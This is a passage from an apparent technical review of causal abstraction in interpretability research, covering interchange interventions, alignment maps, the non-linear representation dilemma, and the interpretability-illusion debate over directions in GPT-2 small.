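Looking for failures can invalidate ordinary error margins, which require the researcher to choose the number of tests in advance and draw them at random. With 738 such tests, for example, a standard bound puts the true IIA within 5 percentage points of the measured one, with 95 percent confidence. This guarantee doesn't hold if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. It also fails if the researcher concentrates on suspected failures, because the average then describes a different set of swaps.

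*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses both problems. The researcher first declares the distribution of inputs and interventions that the average covers. A confidence sequence then provides an interval after every test. With 95 percent confidence, all the intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time. The researcher can also test suspicious swaps more often and give each result less weight to compensate. If a kind of swap comes up four times as often as declared, each of its results counts for a quarter as much. A fixed share of the tests still follows the declared distribution, which limits how much any one result can count.

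Asiaee tried this on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The descriptions were 12 simplified versions of the network, each keeping 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each test copied the activations of randomly chosen neurons from another image's run and checked whether the original and the simplified network still gave the same answer. The table shows the results for the version that kept the 256 neurons whose activations varied most across images.

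| Chance of swapping each neuron | Measured agreement | Tests needed to certify at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | not certified |
| 10% | 99% | 64 |

None of the 12 versions reached 90 percent when each neuron had a 50 percent chance of being swapped, but several did when the chance was 10 percent. The same simplified network can therefore pass or fail depending on which interventions are declared. The 64 tests were enough because the method narrows its intervals when the results vary little, while a simpler method that ignores the variation needed 1,141.

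Asiaee also tested a claim about which parts of GPT-2 small choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Copying 13 attention heads (components that move information between words) from a normal run into a run on an altered sentence restored, on average, 97 percent of the model's preference for the right name. Asiaee could certify at least 90 percent after 102 tests.

Concentrating on suspected failures did not always save time. For the digit network in the table, it raised the number of tests needed from 64 to 131, although it was more useful for finding failures. A description with a certified average of 90 percent can still fail on every swap for one input in twenty. As Asiaee acknowledges, a precise estimate of a description's score doesn't show that the description captures the network's causal structure.

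### When the network is wrong

Once researchers know where a description fails, they can revise it to include the exceptions. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues question whether including them always makes the description a better explanation.

Suppose a network fits the equality circuit except on one pair of different objects. This pair puts it in the state it normally reaches for equal pairs, so the network gives the wrong answer. We could replace B2 with a variable B2* that is 1 for this pair and for all equal pairs. The new model fits perfectly, and on the strict definition the network implements it rather than the original circuit.

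But B2* has the correct value for the odd pair, since the pair is on its list, so if the network represents B2*, it has not misrepresented anything. Only the original circuit lets us say that the network answered wrongly because it represented two different objects as the same. With B2*, a researcher could still cause a misrepresentation by overwriting neurons, but the network's own mistake would not count as one.

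Geiger and colleagues give two further reasons why the simpler model may explain more. First, if a larger system corrects the wrong answer, the simple circuit describes the behavior that the correction pushes the network toward. Second, a list of known exceptions does not help predict new ones, while simple algorithms may predict better in general because learning systems tend to find compact solutions to hard tasks.

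In a formal sense, the simple circuit describes an ideal network. Beckers and colleagues prove that if each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, one can always change the low-level rules so that the high-level model fits exactly. But the changes may be large, so the existence of this ideal network doesn't show that the actual network is close to it.

The more accurate model is easier to justify when the simpler model's errors follow a pattern. Suppose a network treats any two numbers within 0.1 of each other as the same. The equality circuit would mispredict the network's answer for every unequal pair in that range, while a variable for "differ by at most 0.1" would predict all of these answers and is hardly more complicated. Someone deciding whether to rely on the network's answers would want to know about this variable. There is more reason to keep the equality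 circuit if the plan is to train the network further on exact equality, because the answers it mispredicts are the ones the training should change.

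## How freely neurons may be recombined into variables

Trained networks rarely represent each variable in its own group of neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, which is an invertible change of coordinates such as the rotation DAS learns.

Geiger and colleagues call this change of coordinates a translation. A high-level model is an abstraction under translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the translated network. They propose this as the meaning of "the network implements the algorithm". Their definition doesn't specify whether the permitted translations are only rotations, all invertible linear functions (whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs), or all invertible functions. If the permitted class is wide enough, then by this definition systems implement algorithms that few people would attribute to them.

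### A circuit that never compares the second pair

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with another circuit for the equality task. It has the same inputs, A1 to A4, and gives the same answers, but its inner variables are different:

- D1 = 1 if A1 equals A2, otherwise 0
- D2 = 1 if the relations in the two pairs match, otherwise 0 (computed directly from all four inputs)
- C = D2

D1 does not affect the answer, and no variable stands for "second pair same". Even so, we can translate this circuit into the original one. Let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise. This translation is invertible, because B1 and B2 together determine D1 and D2. On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the new circuit gives D1 = 1 and D2 = 0, which translates into B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, the values in the original circuit.

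Suppose we now want to set B1 to 0 on this input. In the original circuit, B2 stays at 0 and C becomes 1. If we only fix D1 at 0 in the new circuit, D2 is still 0, so B2 changes to 1 and C stays at 0, which is wrong. The correct translation replaces two rules at once:

- D1 = 0
- D2 = 1 if A3 differs from A4, otherwise 0

D2 is now 1, so B2 is 0 and C is 1, as required. (The paper instead prints the replacements for setting B1 to 1.) Setting B2 to 1 means replacing D2's rule with "copy D1". If that replacement is already in place, setting B1 to 0 must fix D2 at 0 instead of making it compare A3 with A4. With these adjustments, the operations combine just as ordinary interventions do, and the two circuits agree under all of them.

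The new circuit therefore implements the original one if the class of translations is wide enough. But it compares A3 with A4 separately only when a researcher intervenes on B1 and writes that comparison into D2's rule, so the researcher has added a step of the algorithm that they were supposed to find in the circuit.

### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers of mind have faced a similar problem for decades. Many hold that to have a mind is to implement the right computation. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that this cannot be correct, because every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine defined by a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. John Searle made a similar argument in the early 1990s.

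In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) reconstructs Putnam's argument. The example pairs an automaton that alternates between states A and B with a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in the same physical state twice, because outside influences such as radiation keep changing it slightly. We can therefore use "A" for the physical states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" for the others. Under this mapping, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA. The same method works for any automaton without inputs.

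Chalmers replies that an implementation must also match what the automaton would have done under other conditions. If the weather had been different, the rock might have left state A for a physical state that the mapping doesn't cover. The automaton may also have states it never entered during those seven minutes, and the mapping must get their transitions right too.

But Chalmers shows that these requirements are easy to meet. Suppose one part of the rock, a clock, reliably passes through a fixed sequence of states, and another part, a dial, stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we map the clock's states to the automaton's actual run. With the dial at 2, we map them to a run that starts from a state not yet covered, and so on until every state is covered. The transitions are now reliable, and the rock still implements every automaton that takes no inputs.

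*On implementing a computation* (Chalmers 1994) sets a stronger requirement for automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and these parts must affect one another as the components do, a structure that a clock and a dial lack.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton, which is the series of states the automaton passes through on one run. Chalmers grants that Putnam's mapping reproduces a trace, so he and Bishop disagree about whether a trace is enough for implementation. For neural networks it clearly isn't, since a trace contains no information about interventions.

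Constructive abstraction meets both of Chalmers's demands, since it requires separate groups of neurons and agreement under interventions. An alignment map weakens the demand for separate parts, because it can define new parts from any mixture of neurons.

### Every algorithm in every network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that this weakening can make the condition empty. If any invertible function may serve as an alignment map, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

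- It is possible to list all the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate in a suitable layer, with at least one coordinate left over in every layer.
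- The network solves the task.

The conclusion covers interchange interventions, including those with several sources and those that copy values from runs with earlier swaps. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent is therefore achievable in principle for any proposed algorithm.

The assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformer language models with random weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a trained equality network and found no two with the same activations. A language model with a large vocabulary might be unable to produce certain words, which would violate the third assumption, but this seems rare in practice.

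The hand-built network violates the second assumption, because the inputs 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both set all its hidden neurons to 0. The hidden neurons therefore lose information that the rival circuit needs to compare the first object with the third. Without that information, no fixed write or alignment map can make the network follow the rival circuit, which rules out this kind of false match.

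### An alignment map that contains the answers

The proof is easier to follow with a small example. Imagine a network that solves the equality task for objects that are 0 or 1 but, unlike the hand-built one, keeps all 16 inputs distinct. Suppose one of its layers has two neurons, and someone claims that this layer carries a single variable from the rival circuit, "the second object equals the fourth". We can build an alignment map that makes every swap succeed:

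1. Number the inputs from 1 to 16. Let the map turn the activations for input n into the pair (n, n). Each coordinate now identifies the whole input, so we can work out the rival's variable from the first coordinate alone.
2. To swap the variable, copy the first coordinate from the source. If the base is input 12 and the source is input 7, the result is (7, 12), which no ordinary run produces.
3. The inverse map must turn (7, 12) back into activations. Since no ordinary run determines what these should be, we can choose them. We work out what the rival circuit would answer for base 12 with the variable's value from input 7, then pick an unused activation vector that makes the network give this answer.
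4. Do the same for every other pair of different inputs. Infinitely many activation vectors lead to each answer, so we never have to use one twice, and the map stays invertible.

So the alignment map is a table of the rival's answers. The full proof works layer by layer and allows any number of variables. It also covers infinite lists of inputs, because there are more real numbers than items in any list, even an infinite one.

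Requiring the same write on every input ruled out the rival in the hand-built network. That requirement no longer helps, because in the new coordinates the write for source 7 is always "put 7 in the first coordinate". The write depends on the base only after the inverse map has turned the coordinates back into activations.

The construction depends on the network's ability to do the task only when a swap changes nothing. For example, if the source and the base are both input 12, the swap gives (12, 12), which maps back to the ordinary activations, so the network must answer correctly. For all other swaps, the answer comes from the table. This helps explain why alignment maps can also succeed on networks that cannot do the task.

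### Maps that training can find

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it or that it would work on new data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps of different complexity. The simplest maps assigned individual neurons to variables. The next were linear, like those of DAS. The most complex were reversible networks, which are non-linear but consist of steps that a computer can undo exactly. Adding or widening layers in a reversible network gives the map more freedom.

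For the equality circuit, linear maps gave results like those of the original DAS study, with a sharp drop in IIA in the third layer. With reversible networks, which are more flexible, IIA was close to 100 percent in all three layers. The drop therefore depends on the choice of map, and a researcher using only linear maps might conclude that the relations are available early and have largely disappeared by the third layer.

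Flexible maps also make it harder to tell algorithms apart. In a related task with three pairs of objects, the answer is yes if the objects match in the middle pair and in at least one other pair. One algorithm computes "first and middle" and "middle and last", then checks whether either holds. Another computes "middle" and "first or last", then checks whether both hold. The second algorithm fit better with linear maps, especially in later layers, but both fit almost perfectly in every layer when the maps were reversible networks.

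Sutter and colleagues then tested untrained equality networks with random weights. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 percent on the first layer in the best of five attempts. As they trained the network, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

No map worked well for one algorithm, whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50 percent even when the maps were reversible networks. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists if the assumptions hold, so Sutter and colleagues investigated the failure. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps reached over 99 percent on those same swaps, but with 1.28 million swaps it could not exceed 55 percent even on the training data. The map was probably too small to memorize that many swaps.

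The network also makes this variable hard to use. In the third layer, the closest inputs that shared both relations were about 45 times closer together than the closest inputs that did not. Among the raw inputs, the ratio was only about two. So the first object's identity is probably still present, but only as tiny differences between activations that the network treats alike. This failure reflects something about the network, although a larger map might overcome it.

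### Names in random language models

Sutter and colleagues got the same result with four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which John gives an apple to Mary. The proposed algorithm has one variable for the order of the names. It answers with the first name if the person named second gives the object, and with the second name otherwise.

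Only the two larger models learned the task, but reversible networks made the algorithm fit models of all four sizes. With random weights, IIA was close to 100 percent for every size. After full training, IIA was somewhat lower for the two smaller models, perhaps because their activations had concentrated in a few directions.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through its training. The model began to solve the task at around step 3,000, but a map with eight layers scored close to 100 percent from the beginning. Maps with one or two layers reached 100 percent only later in training. Linear maps came close only when training was complete, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

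These scores come from held-out sentences, so the maps had not just memorized their training examples. The theorem does not guarantee that maps will generalize this way, and Sutter and colleagues do not know why these did. It may be partly because the held-out sentences used the same names as the training sentences. When the researchers tested with new names, they could not find a map that worked for the random model. For the trained model, the reversible network still scored 100 percent, and a linear map did reasonably well. This suggests that the map for the random model depended on particular names, while the trained model represents the order of the names in a more general way.

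### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest way to avoid the theorem is to allow only linear maps. A rotation of a layer with 16 neurons has 120 free angles, far too few to store an answer for every pair of inputs. The restriction also makes sense because each neuron first takes a weighted sum of the previous layer, so later layers can easily use information that is available as a weighted sum.

Geiger and colleagues list many studies that successfully used linear methods to locate variables, including variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and the truth of statements. They say they know of no pretrained large language model in which anyone has shown that a causal variable is represented non-linearly.

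Smaller networks do provide an example. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a magnitude, then added everything up. Suppose there are two symbols, A and B, with one axis each, and the first symbol in a sequence has size 1 and the second has size 0.1 (the numbers are invented):

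| Sequence | Activations | First activation minus second |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) | 1.1 |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) | −1.1 |

The two activations always add up to 1.1, so all four points lie on one line. The position along this line encodes both symbols, and copying it from another run copies both. No rotation can give the second symbol a direction of its own. A non-linear map can separate the symbols by using the difference between the two activations. The sign of the difference gives the first symbol, and an absolute value above 1 means that the second symbol is the same as the first.

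The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. Researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers in a helix. No single direction captures a circle, but a linear map can isolate the plane it lies in. Olah and Jermyn (2024) argue that such cases are compatible with linear representation, which in their view concerns how features add and scale rather than how many dimensions they have. A model trained on the board game Othello at first seemed to represent the board non-linearly, but researchers later found a linear representation.

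*Parasite Features* (2026) cites a growing list of studies, several from 2026, as evidence that models use representations too complex for the linear hypothesis. A variable may therefore be present in another form even if a linear search doesn't find it. *Parasite Features* recommends trying more expressive maps when a linear search fails, but warns that they are more likely to find spurious causal pathways.

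Using only linear maps doesn't guarantee a correct result either. DAS could raise IIA in random networks once the hidden layer was large enough, and in Sutter and colleagues' experiments linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. *Parasite Features* reports that linear maps can also imitate a variable by linking causally unrelated features.

### Accuracy against complexity

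Another option is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers who use probes have debated this for years, because a powerful probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the activations. Different researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorize, reporting accuracy and complexity together, or measuring how compactly the probe and the activations together describe the data. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never settled the debate, and it has now resumed over alignment maps.

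In the Pythia results, a one-layer map fails on the model early in training and succeeds later, which suggests that it relies on something the model learned. The eight-layer map succeeds throughout training, so its success provides no such evidence. But it is unclear how much additional accuracy would justify an additional layer. Based on their results, Sutter and colleagues lean toward the linear hypothesis for this task, but they say they cannot justify that intuition formally. They advise researchers to use linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise to weigh accuracy against complexity case by case.

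*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) builds a limit into its definition of a representation by allowing only linear maps that do not lengthen any vector. The limit prevents a map from magnifying tiny differences, such as those that distinguish the first object in the equality network. But it would also exclude a variable that a network stores at a very small scale and amplifies in a later layer.

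### Constraints from outside the network

A limit on complexity applies to every variable alike, whereas *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes limits drawn from theories of the subject matter. The paper argues that the search for alignment maps is currently essentially unconstrained, which makes results hard to reproduce and generalize. It proposes using linguistic theory to state in advance which maps are acceptable, in a form that experiments can refute, and includes case studies on speech sounds and word structure.

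For example, linguists say that "b" differs from "p" in the same way that "d" differs from "t", because the first sound in each pair is voiced and the second is not. One could require a map for voicing to treat both pairs alike, so that a swap learned on "b" and "p" also works on "d" and "t". A map that only stored the answers for "b" and "p" would fail this test. (This illustration is not from the paper.)

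Such a constraint gives some reason, besides a map's outputs, to choose that map. But it could exclude the correct map if the network processes language in a way that no linguist has described. Many tasks also lack a comparable theory.

Philosophers have considered the more general constraint that a system's parts must be natural. Chalmers discusses this as an objection to Putnam, whose states A and B are arbitrary collections of physical states. He does not pursue it because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support the objection. For neural networks, one could treat single neurons as the natural parts, but this would exclude most distributed representations.

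### Recoding within a block and across blocks

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start from a constructive abstraction that already holds, in which each high-level variable has its own block of coordinates. They ask which changes of coordinates are certain to preserve it.

Any invertible change within a block, linear or not, preserves every abstraction built on the blocks. So does moving coordinates to new positions, as long as we keep track of which block each one belongs to. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction.

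Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the problem using two binary variables, X1 and X2, that form separate blocks. They replace X1 with Y1, which is 1 if X1 and X2 differ and 0 otherwise, and keep X2 under the name Y2. Setting X1 to 0 now means copying Y2 into Y1, so it no longer fixes a coordinate at a constant value. The same happened in the second equality circuit, where setting B2 to 1 meant copying D1 into D2.

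A change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose one block contains two bits, and the high-level variable records only whether they are equal. Flipping both bits whenever a bit in another block is 1 preserves this variable, because it doesn't affect whether the two bits are equal. It would not preserve a variable that recorded their exact values.

The theorem implies that two researchers who find the same block for B1 will agree about the effects of setting B1, even if they describe the block with different internal coordinates, provided each of them intervenes on the whole block. In a small test with artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues trained one reference network and ten others to compress and reconstruct the same observations. Four of the ten reconstructed the observations accurately enough to use. Edits to a block in the reference network had nearly the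 intended effect when the researchers transferred them to these four.

But the theorem doesn't determine which blocks to start from. The alignment map in Sutter and colleagues' proof puts information about the whole input into every coordinate, so it would mix the blocks of almost any sensible description. To reject the map for this mixing, a researcher would already need to know the right blocks, and in a trained network an alignment map is supposed to find them.

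### A minimal notion of implementation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion that a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers if every invertible function is allowed. They think abstraction under translation is a suitable definition of implementation even then, but they call it a minimal notion and deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

Their argument starts from interventionism, the view that explaining something means knowing how to change it and what would happen if things were different. An alignment map with an IIA of 100 percent gives a researcher this kind of control. It translates each intervention on the algorithm into an operation on the network with the predicted result, and the operations combine properly, so the researcher can change one variable without changing the others. Anyone who objects that the network doesn't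 really use the algorithm must therefore appeal to something other than control. The proof could even serve as a method for obtaining control.

This control has limited value, however, when the map is a table of answers. To build the table, a researcher must run the algorithm on every combination of base and source and find activations that produce each result. The researcher can then make the network give the algorithm's answers, but could do the same with any other algorithm for the task.

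Geiger and colleagues also stress that the maps are hard to find, saying that even reversible networks with several layers could not learn them. This is true for the algorithm based on the first object's identity, but for the other algorithms Sutter and colleagues often found maps that scored close to 100 percent, so we can't rely much on the maps being hard to find.

The minimal notion also changes what it means for a network to represent something. In the hand-built network, a particular state of H1 and H2 represents "first pair same". In the second equality circuit, Geiger and colleagues suggest that the operation of setting B1 to 1 represents it. When A1 equals A2, this operation changes nothing, and in that sense the circuit already represents "same". This is a much weaker sense of representation than most people intend when they say that a network represents a relation.

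Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is not enough to understand a network without an assumption about how networks encode information. Geiger and colleagues agree that it is not enough for explanation, so the two groups differ mainly over whether causal abstraction alone should be called "implementation". Geiger and colleagues also require an explanatory algorithm to help predict what the network will do in new situations, and they expect the right restrictions on alignment maps to vary with the kind of system and the task.

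## When a swap works through a pathway the network does not use

Unlike an unrestricted alignment map, a rotation has too few free angles to store a table of answers. But even a swap along a single direction can produce the predicted output through neurons that have no effect in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and demonstrate it with a network of three hidden neurons.

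### A swap through two idle neurons

The network copies its input, a number x, to its output y:

- h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x
- y = 2 × h2 + h3

The input reaches the output through h3. The neuron h1 also equals x, but it is disconnected, so changing it does not affect the output. The neuron h2 is dormant. It is 0 on every input, so copying its value from another run changes nothing, but setting it to any nonzero value would change the output.

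Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5. The table shows what different swaps do.

| Copied from the source | Hidden neurons after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the reading along the direction is 1/√2 for the base and 5/√2 for the source. The swap adds the difference, 4/√2, along the direction, which comes to (2, 2, 0). The hidden neurons become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

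The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so this direction has an IIA of 100 percent, just like h3. The two inputs differ along this direction only because of h1, but the swap affects the output only through h2. Because the direction mixes the two neurons, the swap turns a difference in h1 into a change in h2. Makelov and colleagues prove that the effect is strongest when the direction contains equal amounts of both neurons, as it does here.

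DAS, which looks only for directions that give the predicted output, has no reason to prefer h3 to this direction.

### Name position in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues tested whether this happens in a real language model, GPT-2 small. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, which the model has to complete with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers, called name movers, use this signal to pick the other name.

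The signal travels through the residual stream, a vector of 768 numbers at each word. Every layer adds its results to this vector, including the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feedforward network that reads from the stream. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but the earlier research found that it contributes very little to this task. It has 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected from its output.

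Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names, so a successful swap makes the model assign a higher probability to the repeated name than to the correct one. They scored swaps by the fractional drop in logit difference, which is the log odds of the correct name over the repeated one. A score of 0 percent means no change. At 100 percent the average logit difference is zero, and above that the repeated name is favored on average.

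| What the researchers swapped | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Before a swap, the average odds are about 33 to 1 in favor of the right name, and a drop of 46.7 percent leaves about 6 to 1. This is a large effect for one direction in an MLP that seems to do nothing for the task, but most of it disappears without the disconnected part. Swapping the whole MLP slightly raises the odds of the right name. In the toy network, too, swapping h1 and h2 together has no effect, although swapping one direction in their plane does.

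The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so "disconnected part" here means the part that three name movers do not respond to. The direction is also similar to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for unrelated directions.

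Overfitting probably doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording. In the most informative control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence about what the MLP has learned.

### Two pathways that cancel

One could also say that the MLP contains two real pathways for name position, and that swapping one direction separates them. In the toy network, swapping along (1, −1, 0)/√2 from 5 into 1 lowers the output from 1 to −3. This direction and (1, 1, 0)/√2 therefore have equal and opposite effects, which cancel when both change together.

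Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definition of the true explanation that would rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because strong effects that cancel almost exactly are probably rare. They also argue that a suitable direction should exist in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Most MLPs seem to play no significant role in any given task, so it would be surprising if all of these did.

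Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. DAS found directions in MLPs that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but removing the disconnected part of these directions eliminated the effect. This may explain why an earlier method, which changes a fact by editing an MLP's weights, also works in layers that don't seem to store the fact. They show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway.

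### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that h3, which everyone regards as the right answer in the toy network, would also fail the test of removing the disconnected part.

The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so a change to the hidden neurons affects the output only if it has a component along (0, 2, 1). The direction of h3, (0, 0, 1), splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Swapping along the connected part alone, from 5 into 1, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By this calculation, h3 loses 80 percent of its effect and would count as an illusion.

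However, the result depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the code for the original experiments rescales it to length 1, and they say that this would make the loss even larger. In fact it removes the loss:

| Direction | Output, full direction | Output, connected part | Output, connected part rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

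Even so, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in the toy network. Without rescaling, h3 looks worse than the supposed illusion. Both pass with rescaling, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction, and the connected part of every other direction points along it. The test is more informative for the MLP in GPT-2, which has up to 768 connected dimensions. The drop from 46.7 to 13.5 percent can't come from a shortened vector, because the code rescales the vector.

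Wu and colleagues' broader argument doesn't depend on this calculation. A network's inputs produce only some of the possible activation vectors. In the toy network, these are the vectors (x, 0, x), which form a line. That line need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers don't respond to, so a good representation will usually have a disconnected part. They regard this as an ordinary fact about network geometry and agree that cases like the MLP in GPT-2 will be common.

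They also question the evidence from GPT-2:

- Swapping the MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of answers. Wu and colleagues would interpret such a low IIA as a failure to find anything, since the model itself gets about 92 percent of the sentences right.
- The fractional drop can exaggerate small changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, the drop is about 50 percent, although the model's behavior has hardly changed.
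- In the experiment on facts, DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts and the researchers tested it on the same pair. The high-level model was in effect "return the source's answer", which many directions could satisfy.

On the second point, Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of this size matters because several components usually share a task. Three components that each shifted the odds this much would together change the answer. This argument is reasonable for GPT-2, which has strong initial preferences on these sentences.

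The two groups agree about where the information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found an IIA of about 70 percent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 percent in the MLP. The IIA before that layer was about 11 percent, and they traced the increase mainly to the layer's attention heads, whose combined output had an IIA of 48 percent. The IIA for each head alone was 0, so no single head carried the information.

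### Rotating the toy network

Wu and colleagues also show that the toy network has more than one correct description. If we rotate the coordinates so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes an axis, the network computes x − x + x, with one term from each coordinate. We can regard either the first or the third term as the copy of the input.

Makelov and colleagues had already described a rotation that reverses the roles completely. Its new axes are:

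- d1 = (1, 1, 0)/√2
- d2 = (−1, 1, −2)/√6
- d3 = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

On input x, the reading along d1 is x/√2, and the output weight for d1 is √2, so the input reaches the output through d1. The reading along d2 varies with the input, but its output weight is 0, so d2 is disconnected. The reading along d3 is 0 on every input, but its output weight is √3, so d3 is dormant. The direction of h3 is a mixture of d2 and d3, so anyone who started from these coordinates would call h3 the illusion.

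Makelov and colleagues accept this, and say that the distinction between disconnected, dormant and faithful directions is artificial in the toy network, which they use only to explain the idea. In GPT-2, the residual stream corresponds to h3 and the MLP to h1 and h2, so a rotation that reversed the roles would have to mix MLP activations with residual stream activations. They argue against such mixing because heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work, with MLPs important for recalling facts and heads for manipulating text in the prompt. They say that allowing it would greatly weaken the case for calling the MLP direction illusory.

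So the dispute is largely about which parts of a network count as its units. Measurements of the toy network's output cannot settle it, because both sets of coordinates describe the same function.

### Activations that no input produces

The illusory swap gives (3, 2, 1), and swapping h3 gives (1, 0, 5). No input produces either vector, so this can't be a reason to object to the illusory swap alone.

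*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that swaps easily push activations outside their normal range. Suppose a network's activations for one class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Swaps of single coordinates between every pair of points stay inside the region only when it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

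They found such departures, which they call divergent representations, with three common methods in language models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping with Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered activations differed from normal ones more than two samples of normal activations differed from each other.

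A departure is harmless to many claims if later layers don't respond to it. In the hand-built equality network, no input can set H1 and H2 both to 0.5, because at most one of them is positive for any input. But everything after them depends only on their sum, so setting both to 0.5 has the same effect as setting H1 to 1 and H2 to 0. The departure doesn't matter to the claim that H1 and H2 together carry B1, but it would matter to a claim about what H1 contributes by itself. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim.

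They call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning one that is inactive on normal inputs. In their example, a layer of four numbers (a, b, c, d) feeds three neurons:

- u1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- u2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- u3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

An input belongs to class A if the sum of the three neurons is above 0, and to class B otherwise. Class A inputs produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate u1 and u2 respectively. Class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the neurons. No input activates u3.

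Suppose a researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

| Class B vector | After the addition | Neurons u1, u2, u3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

The intervention succeeds both times, but in the first row it works only through u3. A researcher who looked only at the answers could not tell. If we move either altered vector to the nearest mixture of the two class A vectors, we get (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network assigns to class B. The average difference is therefore a poor guide to what makes something an A in this network.

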